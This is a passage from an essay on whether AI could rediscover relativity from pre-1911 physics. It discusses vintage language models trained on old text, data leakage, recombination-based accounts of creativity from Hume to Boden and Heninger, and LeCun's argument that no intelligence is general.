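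GPT-1900 sometimes came close to that idea. It once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature*. But it didn't develop the thought, and it failed in most cases. More often it imitated the language of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

The model card gives this version a score of 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, but doesn't explain the scale or give a human score for comparison. The score is also inflated because it comes from the point in training when the model did best on that evaluation. A later version did better.

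Hla's prompts gave the model substantial hints. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations to choose from, and we know only in hindsight that the photoelectric effect was one of the important ones. As 张 reports, Hla even gave the model Einstein's lift thought experiment, which was a large part of the discovery. The rewards could also leak later knowledge, since whoever designs them knows which answers turned out to be right.

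A test that gave a machine no prompt would be unfair, because Einstein had prompts. He began to think about gravity in 1907 while writing a review of relativity that the physicist Johannes Stark had commissioned. Physicists of the time also discussed which problems mattered. In a lecture in 1900, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves. The other concerned how heat energy is shared among molecules. Both turned out to be important. An examiner could fairly give a machine Kelvin's lecture, along with the problems from the same period that led nowhere.

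### Talkie

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a much larger vintage model. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments.

They raise Hassabis's question about general relativity, but talkie can't be used to test it, because relativity was in the textbooks by 1930. Talkie could attempt later inventions, and their examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. So far they have reported easier tests. In one, talkie saw a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and had 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. The best was a program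 for decoding a cipher. Talkie had seen the encoding program, which shifted each letter five places forward, and it changed a plus sign to a minus.

That is a small but real step beyond its training, since Python did not exist in 1930. Inventing a theory would be a far larger step.

Levine and colleagues found it difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training data. A library may give a book the wrong date, or an old book may have a modern introduction. They built a filter to catch such cases, but some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations still got into talkie. This knowledge is patchy, though, and talkie answered no when somebody asked whether there would be a second world war, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* (2026).

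Modern AI can also introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to grade talkie's answers during training and to hold practice conversations with it. They admit this influenced talkie's behaviour.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks broadly for leakage by measuring how well models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. GPT-1900 needed 40% more information to encode the later text than the earlier text, and talkie needed 41% more, so little of the later text seems to have leaked into either model's training data. But this average could easily miss a single leaked page about relativity, which would be enough to invalidate the test.

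The same paper introduces a third model, TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is closest to the one Hassabis suggested.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | What it could still rediscover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | Special and general relativity |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | General relativity, with Einstein's early work on it already published |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | Neither |

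### Why a failure proves little so far

All these models are small by current standards. GPT-1900 can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few to hold Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, which ran to about thirty pages.

They also know much less than modern models, even about the past. *Chronologic* (2026) is a benchmark of how well language models represent the past. On its knowledge questions, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Poor scanning is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

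Language is another limitation. Much of the physics and mathematics Einstein used was written in German or French, so a model trained mainly on English would have missed many of his sources.

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a model that summer at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3, which dates from 2020. They estimated that there was enough historical text to reach the level of the original ChatGPT. But *Chronologic* still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie in September. Even the planned models would be far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which can't take the test because its training text includes many accounts of relativity.

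Some researchers try to get round this by disguising the problem. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms. For relativity, a disguise may not be enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival theories and asked which one reinterpreted the facts in a new way. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the names were shown, but only 48%, no better than chance, when they were hidden. It still picked Einstein's theory every time, because it could recognise the equations whatever the symbols were called.

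A better alternative may be to invent a world with unfamiliar laws of physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests this alongside historical tests. No model can have read about the invented laws, so this would be a cleaner test of a modern model than a test set in 1911. If AI could find simple theories in invented worlds but not in ours, the remaining laws of our world might be too complicated or too hard to test. But unlike the laws Einstein discovered, the laws of an invented world have to be chosen by someone, who must make them neither too obvious nor impossible to find.

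### What Einstein had to add

Another objection to the test is that Einstein only had to combine existing ideas to arrive at relativity. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) makes a similar point, that James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism already contained the beginnings of special relativity. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues instead that special relativity required abandoning the concepts of 1905 rather than recombining them.

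The objection is at its most convincing for special relativity. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published the theory's central equations by 1904. They convert one observer's measurements of place and time into those of another who is moving at a steady speed. The equation for time is:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and place of an event for the first observer, t′ is its time for the second observer, v is the second observer's speed, and c is the speed of light. The equation implies that a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light advances eight hours while ten pass for us.

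Lorentz regarded t′ as a mathematical convenience and thought the true time was the time measured at rest in the ether. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré went further, explaining by 1900 that moving observers would get something like t′ if they set their clocks by exchanging light signals. He also doubted that there was any absolute time, and Einstein and Solovine had read him on the subject in Bern. But Poincaré kept the ether and still distinguished true time from apparent time.

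Einstein dropped the distinction and, in Zahavy's account, treated t′ as "time plain and simple". He also derived Lorentz's equations without needing the ether, from just two assumptions: that all observers moving at a steady speed find the same laws of physics, and that they all measure the same speed of light.

Einstein's main contribution to special relativity was to remove the assumption that everybody shares the same time, which Poincaré had already questioned in print. Removing an assumption isn't quite recombination, and it may be what the philosopher Margaret Boden called transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a way of thinking. But a machine can also try removing assumptions systematically. Zahavy himself thinks current systems could eliminate mistaken constraints by testing different subsets of the axioms. Of the two theories, special relativity looks much more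 within reach of a machine that searches.

General relativity also drew on other people's work, but Einstein had more to add.

| What was available | Who supplied it | What Einstein did with it |
|---|---|---|
| All objects fall at the same rate | Galileo, with precise tests by Loránd Eötvös | Took it as a sign that gravity and acceleration are the same |
| Space and time as a single four-dimensional whole | Hermann Minkowski, 1908 | Let matter and energy curve it |
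| The mathematics of curved spaces | Bernhard Riemann and others; Grossmann showed Einstein how to use it | Used the curvature to describe gravity |
| A way to describe energy, momentum and pressure together | Max von Laue | Made it the source of gravity |

Physicists had known for centuries that objects fall at the same rate, and the mathematics of curved spaces had existed for decades, but nobody had connected the two before Einstein developed general relativity. Calling his theory a recombination of existing ideas doesn't explain how he knew which of the countless possible combinations to try. He used the equivalence principle, which he had formulated himself, to guide his search. Even so, he needed Grossmann's help to find the mathematics, and the theory took him eight years to finish.

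### Whether a person would pass

Nearly everybody would fail Hassabis's test, which is why Chen and colleagues refuse to make revolutionary discoveries a requirement for general intelligence.

Hassabis can answer that he is asking what a human brain is capable of, rather than what most people achieve. Einstein's brain was built much like everyone else's, so his success shows what that kind of brain can do. But his university classmates had the same kind of brain, and almost none of them made a discovery on that scale. A machine could fail the test and still be as general as they were. Passing the test is therefore much more informative than failing it.

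Deutsch's standard suggests a fairer comparison, with ordinary people. A mechanic who works out that a car stalls only on wet Tuesdays because its owner parks under a leaking gutter on Mondays has come up with an explanation that was in no manual. Most adults do something like this from time to time, so a machine that couldn't would lack a common human ability.

If a machine is given thousands of attempts, on the grounds that thousands of physicists were at work in 1911, it should have to choose its best answer before anyone who knows the right one sees any of its answers. Einstein had to recognise for himself that his idea was worth eight years of work. Without this rule, a modern reader searching ten thousand answers for relativity may find a promising sentence that the machine did nothing with, like GPT-1900's remark about pulses of light.

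The examiners would also need to decide what counts as a pass. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity and mathematically simpler than Einstein's. It could not explain Mercury's orbit, but astronomers were used to attributing that to other causes. It also implied that gravity does not bend light, which nobody could rule out until the solar eclipse of 1919. A machine that came up with Nordström's theory from the physics of 1911 would fail Hassabis's test, even though very few physicists of the time could have done the same.

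## The objection that human thought only recombines what it has

Critics of language models often say they only recombine their training text. Recombination means making something new by joining or rearranging existing ideas, parts or skills. This fairly describes much of what the models produce. But if people also come up with new things this way, only recombining doesn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence, because by that standard people would lack it too.

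### Hume and the missing shade of blue

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that human imagination only recombines what it has. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, part of a treatise he began publishing in 1739, he held that our simplest ideas are faint copies of sensations and feelings we have had. To give a child the idea of scarlet, we show them something scarlet. Hume argued that people born blind have no idea of colours, and that nobody can imagine the taste of a pineapple without having eaten one. More complicated ideas need not be copies of anything. Hume could imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, though he had never seen one.

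In a later book, Hume wrote that the mind's creative power consists only of "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what experience supplies (quoted in Skeptic Ink's *introduction to enquiry and the missing shade of blue*, 2012). For example, we get the idea of a golden mountain by combining the ideas of gold and a mountain.

Hume noticed an exception to his rule that simple ideas are copied from sensations. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue but one, and somebody lays out all the others in order from darkest to lightest. He will notice a gap, and Hume thought the man could also imagine the missing shade. But Hume considered the case "so particular and singular" that it was no reason to change the rule.

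Hume dismissed this exception too quickly, because musical notes and degrees of warmth also form graded series, and a person could presumably fill a gap in any of them. Still, the ability is limited to filling in a shade between two neighbouring ones, and would not give a blind person the idea of blue. Statistical models also estimate missing values from neighbouring ones, so the exception does little to distinguish people from machines.

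Hume's theory does suggest another difference between people and a model trained only on text. The model has never tasted a pineapple, so Hume would say it lacks some of the materials people have. But this is a limit of its experience, and it could still be very good at combining the materials it has.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, divided creativity into three kinds, only one of which she called combinational. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means working within an accepted set of rules to find out what they allow, and transformational creativity means changing the rules.

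Her example of a transformation comes from chemistry. To propose that benzene is a ring, Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. Chemists then spent many years exploring the other ring-shaped molecules that this change had made thinkable.

The benzene ring looks like more than recombination, because no chemist could have reached it by following the old rule. But one could equally say that Kekulé combined the idea of a molecule with the idea of a ring, which everybody already knew. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued that transformation is exploration at a higher level, where the thinker searches among possible sets of rules. Boden replied that only transformation changes the rules. Both descriptions can be true of Kekulé. Boden also admitted that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, because even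 a trivial change to a rule allows something that was impossible before.

Boden's account also supports the objection because she thought that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring and fairly rarely transformed anything. A machine that could combine and explore but never transform would lack something important, but it would still do what creative people do most of the time.

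### Technologies made from earlier technologies

In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, the economist W. Brian Arthur makes a similar claim about inventions. His example is satellite navigation, which engineers built from satellites, computer chips, radio equipment and atomic clocks. Each of these combined earlier devices, and satellite navigation has since become a component of other technologies. Patent records broadly support his claim, according to *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014).

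Arthur allows for one other source of new technology, the discovery of a new natural effect. Radar, for example, depends on metal objects reflecting radio waves. He responds that engineers needed existing radio equipment to use this effect, so they were still combining old technologies. That is true, but somebody had to learn from the world that metal reflects radio waves, because the equipment did not contain that fact. His account therefore works best for inventors who can also make observations, and critics have reason to ask whether a machine can run experiments.

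In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) tested how far combination alone could go. Their program started with a single component, a NAND gate, which is a circuit that outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. At each step, the program wired together up to a dozen existing circuits at random and checked the result against a list of useful functions. Any circuit that performed one of these functions better than competing circuits became a component for later steps.

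In one version, the program took no more than 64,000 steps to produce an 8-bit adder, which correctly adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 255. Such an adder has 16 input wires, which allow 65,536 possible inputs, and nine output wires, which allow 512 possible outputs for each input. There are therefore 512 to the power of 65,536 possible functions, a number with more than 177,000 digits, and only one of them is 8-bit addition.

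The program succeeded because it first found simpler circuits, such as the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit. When the researchers removed the full adder from the wish list, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

Random combination can produce something quite complicated, as long as there are useful things to find along the way. But Arthur and Polak wrote the program's list of goals, and they already knew which simple circuits lead to an adder. The program did worse when they used randomly chosen functions as the intermediate goals, so some of the intelligence in the result was theirs.

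### What two operations can build

"Only recombines" suggests a small power, but mathematicians have known for about a century that it can be an enormous one. In 1924 the logician Moses Schönfinkel introduced combinatory logic, in which everything is made by applying operations to one another. *Adapting Logic to Physics* gives the rules for two of these operations, K and S:

K x y = x

S x y z = x z (y z)

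K takes two things, keeps the first and throws away the second. S takes three things. It applies the first to the third, applies the second to the third, and then applies the first result to the second result.

We can make other operations by combining these. Suppose we want one that simply returns whatever we give it. S K K does this:

S K K x = K x (K x) = x

The first step applies the rule for S. The second applies the rule for K, which keeps the first input, x, and discards the rest.

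S and K are enough to build every function that any computer can calculate. A chess program, a weather forecast and a language model could all be written as long strings of S, K and brackets. *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood* calls this result striking and suggests that an ability to combine functions may help explain how children acquire complicated skills from very little built-in knowledge.

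If human thinking is a kind of computation, as many cognitive scientists assume, then some string of the combinators S and K would go through the same steps as Einstein did. A thinker with only two basic operations could therefore in principle make any discovery that a person could. Somebody who denies that thinking is computation can reject this conclusion, but their argument then rests on that denial, and "it only recombines" adds nothing to it.

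The result depends on combining the pieces freely and with no maximum length, so a particular machine might still recombine in too restricted a way. It also doesn't show that a machine is intelligent. A program that strings S and K together at random is also recombining, and most of what it produces will be useless. If everything is recombination when we look at small enough pieces, then we learn very little about something, good or bad, by calling it recombination.

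### Too many combinations

The difficulty is in finding the right combination. Suppose someone has 1,000 ideas and takes one second to judge each possible set of them.

| Ideas in each set | Number of sets | Time to judge them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 6 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 5 years |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | 1,300 years |
| 5 | 8,250,291,250,200 | 261,000 years |

A computer that judged a million sets a second would take about three months to judge all the sets of five, and more than eight billion years to judge all the sets of ten. These figures leave out the different ways of joining the same ideas. For example, "the heart is like a pump" and "the pump is like a heart" use the same two ideas, but only the first helped medicine.

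Learning more doesn't necessarily make the search easier. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) points out that new components also create more combinations to search.

Arthur and Polak's stepping stones are one way around the problem. Suppose the answer is a particular set of four ideas. Searching for it directly could take 41 billion attempts. But if the four split into two pairs that are each useful alone, a person can find each pair separately, treat it as a single idea, and try combining it with others. That takes at most about 1.5 million attempts. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* proposes that people do something like this, and that it explains how we arrive at complex ideas although we can consider only a few possibilities at a time. This method works only if we can tell that the pairs are worth keeping.

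Hume saw that if the imagination joined ideas by pure chance, people would not so regularly form the same complex ideas. He concluded that a "gentle force" leads us from one idea to another that resembles it, was near it in place or time, or is its cause or effect. Arthur attributes good inventions to something more like craft. He said in Pacific Standard's *Where Does Innovation Come From* that an inventor needs "a superb command of the pieces in a toolbox".

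Boden thought the main obstacle for machines was choosing which combinations were worth keeping. A computer could make new ones "until kingdom come", but hardly any would be interesting, because it lacked the knowledge to weed out the bad ones. Her example was Macbeth's description of sleep as something that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". To see why it works, a reader has to know that people knit to mend clothes as well as to make them, and that sleep mends a worried mind. No AI system in 2009 had such broad knowledge. Language models now do, so her reason no longer applies to them, though knowing a lot doesn't guarantee good choices.

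This suggests that a person who makes what Goertzel calls a "leap" may have picked a good combination out of a vast number without having to try most of the others. It looks like a jump because nobody sees the alternatives that the person never considered. On this reading, the generalisation criterion survives the objection, but the usual complaint that machines only combine has to change. A critic would have to say instead that a machine chooses badly among unfamiliar combinations, which is a better complaint because people can test it.

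### Whether people add new ideas to the stock

Some critics reply that people do more than choose well. In *Creativity Isn't Just Remixing*, the software writer Mike Loukides (2023) agreed that there would have been no Beethoven without Haydn and Mozart, but denied that anyone could get Beethoven by mixing the two. He expected an AI trained on those two composers to produce a dull amalgam.

Heninger (2024), in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, turned this intuition into an argument using the mathematical concept of span. The span of a set of arrows is every point one can reach by stretching them and adding them together. With one arrow pointing east and another pointing north, one can reach any point on a flat floor, but leaving the floor requires a new arrow that points at least partly upwards. By analogy, the span of a set of ideas is everything one can make by recombining them.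 Heninger claims that people can add ideas that widen the span, while neural networks can only work within it.

He would be surprised, for example, if a neural network that had been shown only photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism. He would also be surprised if one trained on Euclid's geometry invented hyperbolic geometry, in which a line has many parallels through the same point.

Heninger's best evidence about people is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and used a few hundred gestures at home. In 1977 the government opened a school with 40 deaf children, and by 1983 there were 400. The teachers tried and failed to teach them lip-reading. When the school brought in an American linguist in 1986, she found that the children had invented their own language, with verb conjugation and some very unusual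 grammar. Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in less than ten years by searching through possible gestures.

The children could not have arrived at a language by blind search, but they may have been born with strong expectations about how language works, which would rule out most of the possibilities before they began. In that case, their success would show what a good prior can do, not that they created something that recombining what they started with could not produce.

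Heninger's evidence about machines is that each layer of a neural network combines the outputs of the previous layer. But he also mentions that the network then passes each combination through a simple function, and this undermines the comparison with arrows. No amount of stretching and adding will turn x and y into x times y. If we are also allowed to square things, it is easy:

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) ÷ 2

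The simple functions in a neural network have a similar effect. With enough of them, the network can approximate multiplication and many other functions, so it isn't confined to the floor. The argument assumes that ideas behave like arrows, and Heninger acknowledges that they may not.

The bigger problem is deciding what counts as a piece. Chess programs often advance a pawn at the edge of the board in the middle of the game, and grandmasters have learned the strategy from them. Heninger doesn't count this as widening the span, because the program only found a new sequence of existing moves. By the same reasoning, Beethoven only found new sequences of existing notes. If we count strategies as the pieces, the chess program added one. A critic must use the same size of piece to judge both machines and people.

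Heninger conceded that his limit would matter much less if a machine could always search through smaller pieces instead, but he thought such a search would often take impossibly long. He may be right, but then the argument again depends on how well a machine searches.

An automatic process has also added something its designers had not supplied. Boden describes an experiment at the University of Sussex in which researchers used random changes and selection to evolve electronic circuits. They wanted an oscillator, which produces a regular signal, but one of the circuits became a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The result depended partly on a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in. Although this was an accident and involved real circuits rather than a neural network, it shows that a machine in contact with the physical world is not limited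 to what people put into it.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi reach a conclusion similar to Heninger's. They think language models that use tools and act by themselves can combine and explore but cannot transform, because they choose each step by predicting what human text would probably contain. They make an exception for models whose later training has pushed them away from imitating people. This exception could cover many models, since developers now routinely reward models for correct answers as well as training them on text.

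A defender of the span argument would have to say in advance what the pieces are, show that people have produced something that no combination of those pieces could give, and show that machines with the same pieces and the same contact with the world fail to do the same. Heninger's list of predictions is a reasonable start.

### How children learn to count

Psychologists have a more detailed argument about whether people can acquire new basic concepts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that nobody can learn one. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets out his reasoning roughly like this:

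1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and testing them.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only out of concepts they already have.
3. Most concepts that have a simple word of their own, such as "dog", cannot be defined in terms of other concepts.
4. So to learn the concept of a dog, a child would have to test a hypothesis that already contained it.

Fodor concluded that almost all such concepts are innate. If he was right, people never acquire a new basic concept, and the objection holds in full. But it is hard to believe that Stone Age babies were born with the concept of a quark.

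Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, accepts the third step and rejects the first two. She objects to the first because some learning involves no hypotheses. An animal that gets sick after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that food from then on. An evolved mechanism makes this change directly, without the animal weighing up alternatives.

Her main example against the second is counting. Infants have a rough sense of quantity and can recognise very small collections exactly, but neither ability gives them the concept of exactly seven. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* summarises how she thinks they get it. Children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Next they work out what "one" means, usually between 24 and 30 months, according to *How to grow a self*. A child at this stage hands over one fish when asked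 for one, but several when asked for any other number. The child slowly learns the next few numbers by matching the words to small collections. Finally the child notices that each step along the list means one more thing, and so understands the words further along.

Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The child first learns the list as a set of empty placeholders, before having the concepts to fill them. Carey argues that the finished concepts are new basic concepts, because they are not definitions built from the earlier ones. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree that people can learn new basic concepts, and think there are also other ways to learn them.

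The philosopher Georges Rey defends Fodor by distinguishing the concepts a person is using from the concepts they possess, which include any they could come to use. He says bootstrapping might bring a concept into use without creating it. Carey replies that this makes the claim empty, because nobody denies that a child who ends up with the concept of seven was capable of getting it.

Carey's reply to Rey is convincing, but counting may not be her best example. *The compositional nature of number concepts* describes a computer model in which a learner moves from the first few numbers to a general understanding of counting by combining simple operations, much as a programmer combines basic commands. If children learn in the same way, the step Carey considers a break with their earlier concepts is a very productive recombination of them. Even *How to grow a self*, which presents her theory favourably,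 describes children as recombining existing concepts into more powerful ones.

If Carey is nevertheless right, people do more than recombine, in the strict sense of defining new concepts from old ones. But neural networks may well do more too. Training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time, and nobody builds the result by writing definitions. This process resembles the learning Carey describes at least as much as the kind Fodor described. Carey doesn't try to use her work against machines, and anyone who did would have to find a way of acquiring concepts that children have and machines lack. One candidate is that children keep acquiring concepts all their lives, whereas the internal numbers of most language models stay fixed while people are using them.

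### Holyoak's poem

Keith Holyoak, a psychologist and poet at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that people and machines create differently, even when they produce similar things. In *Human versus artificial creativity*, an article in the 2026 volume of the *Journal of Creativity*, Holyoak (2025) compared one of his own poems with one by OpenAI's GPT-5.

Both poems started from the same line in a television drama, in which a dying prince says he must search the ashes of his mistakes for a few specks of happiness. Holyoak's house had recently burned down in the Los Angeles fires, and he had watched people in protective suits sifting through the ruins. Within minutes he decided to write a poem called "The Sifter", about an old man searching his memory. He then made almost no progress for three months, because he liked to write in strict rhyme and metre, which didn't suit scattered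 memories. He kept remembering sea grass he had seen swaying in Sweden, which reminded him of the classical Chinese poetry he had once translated. That gave him the idea of alternating formal stanzas with short, bare ones, and he finished in a few days. GPT-5 wrote its poem, 18 lines of rhyming couplets, in less than a minute.

Two expert poets correctly identified the machine's poem without being told which it was. One found it "pretty unoriginal and bland". Holyoak called it "altogether devoid of literary merit", though he admitted that he was biased and that plenty of people write poems just as bad.

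This is a weak test of ability. It compared one poem from each side, and GPT-5 had one attempt and no chance to revise. Holyoak could also draw on a fire, a newborn son and a trip to Sweden, but gave the model only the line from the programme.

His account of his own work also supports the objection more than he intends. He already had the line, the ashes, the sea grass and the Chinese verse, and his breakthrough was to combine two existing forms of poetry. He differed from GPT-5 in having his own experiences to combine, caring about the result, and spending three months rejecting what didn't work.

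Holyoak's main argument compares a shoe with a footprint. Anything that protects a foot in the right way is a shoe, however it was made, but a mark in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it. He thinks art is partly like a footprint, because it expresses the feelings of the person who made it. A machine has no feelings to express, he says, so its art will always be fake, regardless of which poem was better.

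These claims about art could all be true without implying anything about general intelligence. We can judge a system that copes with unfamiliar problems as we judge a shoe, by how well it works, and Holyoak agrees that we would welcome a cure for cancer whatever had found it. He says only that human experience might conceivably provide scientific insights that machines can't easily reach. To use that as a reason to deny that a machine is generally intelligent, he would need to find problems that people solve because they have feelings and that machines fail to solve because they have none.

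## The objection that no intelligence is general

Yann LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people at everything people are good at. But he won't call such machines artificial general intelligence (AGI), because he thinks human intelligence isn't general. "I hate that term," he said of AGI in a lecture reported by Columbia Engineering. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a 2025 talk in Paris in which he said his team at Meta called their goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead.

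The objection matters for the generalisation criterion because the criterion uses people as its standard. If people aren't general, a machine that copes with unfamiliar problems as well as they do isn't general either.

### Blind spots

LeCun thinks people are specialists who seem general to themselves. Evolution equipped us for the problems our ancestors faced. We can't imagine most of the problems we can't handle, so we never notice this limit.

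In a 2019 interview on the AI Podcast, Yann LeCun used heat as an example. A physicist can describe a container of gas with a few numbers, such as its pressure, volume and temperature. A full description would give the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call the missing information entropy, and we experience it as heat. LeCun suggested that the molecules' movements might have a strong structure that our brains aren't built to perceive.

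LeCun's other example was a hypothetical operation in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its roughly one million fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the same information, but signals from points close together in the world would now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where cells connect mainly to their neighbours. LeCun was sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

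Nobody has tried this, but he is probably right that the brain relies on a prior about neighbouring points. A neural network without that prior, in which every unit receives every pixel, would learn scrambled pictures exactly as well as normal ones. But it would usually need many more examples to learn normal pictures than a network with the prior, because it would have to learn which pixels were neighbours.

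LeCun also cites chess, at which he says "we suck" because we can't remember enough branching lines of play. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, says that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is "not objectively good at chess". Carlsen is good only by human standards, and it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

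Carlsen's defeats are a weak argument against human generality, because a generalist should expect to lose to a specialist. They would count against it only if "general" meant being the best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument from Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the other way round. Walking seems simple to us because evolution has already given us most of the ability it requires.

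### The exchange with Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

Legg and Hutter's formula measures universal intelligence, which is success across every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He called a system general if its design could in theory learn anything computable, "given enough time and memory (and data)". He described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with an unlimited paper tape, and it can carry out any calculation a real computer can.

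LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to a report on the trading platform Webull. He conceded that a human brain with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, meaning it could compute anything a Turing machine can. But he said it would be hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems. Deep Blue, for example, examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person checking one position a second by hand, without stopping, would need more than six years to examine that many.

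The concession doesn't help Hassabis much. A home computer from the 1980s would also be Turing complete if it had unlimited memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis's claim was also about *learning* anything computable. A person with a pen can follow any program somebody has already written, but working out the program from examples is much harder.

Hassabis's better argument was that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. They did this with limited time and memory, so the argument doesn't depend on what a brain could do if both were unlimited.

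### Counting functions

LeCun also has what he calls a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" that people are specialised. If a panel of switches is wired to a lamp, the wiring determines whether the lamp is on or off for each setting of the switches. Mathematicians call such a rule a Boolean function.

With n switches there are 2^n possible settings. The lamp can be on or off for each of them, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions.

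| Switches | Settings | Possible functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 6 | 64 | about 18 billion billion |

Suppose 20 bits are enough to describe a device's entire setup. There are only 2^20 such descriptions, or about a million, so the device can produce at most that many different functions. That could cover every function of four switches, but at most one in 4,096 of the functions of five.

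LeCun treats the optic nerve as a million on-off switches, which can form 2^1,000,000 patterns. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions that give a yes or no answer to each pattern. (The interview transcript gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of functions, but that is the number of patterns.) If we generously assume that the brain has a hundred trillion connections and that each takes 32 bits to describe, it could represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions. That is a tiny fraction of the total, because its exponent has 16 digits while the total's exponent has 301,030. LeCun concludes that "we are ridiculously specialized".

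The arithmetic is right, but the same argument applies to anything finite. A computer the size of the Earth would do hardly any better than a brain, so the argument can't help us tell a specialist from a generalist.

Almost all of these functions also have no pattern. The only way to specify one of them is to list its answers, and the list would have far more entries than there are atoms in the visible universe. Nobody could set such a function as a problem or check a solution, so a mind that can't represent it lacks nothing that any other mind could have. The scrambled optic nerve is a better example of a blind spot, because a machine could learn to see despite the scrambling.

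### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, gives a simple version. There is a finite set of cases, each with one of k possible labels, and every way of assigning labels to cases is equally likely to be the true one. A learning algorithm sees the true labels of some of the cases and guesses the rest, and all wrong guesses count equally. Then, for every algorithm and every choice of training cases, the expected share of wrong guesses is:

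(k − 1) ÷ k

With two labels, this is one half, so no algorithm can expect to do better than tossing a coin.

We can see why with just three cases. Suppose an island has red, brown and white mushrooms, and each kind is either edible or poisonous, so there are eight possible islands. A laboratory tests the red and the brown, and we have to guess about the white. The table shows how three rules for guessing would do on each island.

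| Red | Brown | White | "Same as brown" | "Opposite of brown" | "Always edible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible | Edible | Edible | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Edible | Edible | Poisonous | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Edible | Poisonous | Edible | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Edible | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Edible | Edible | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Edible | Poisonous | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
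| Poisonous | Poisonous | Edible | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

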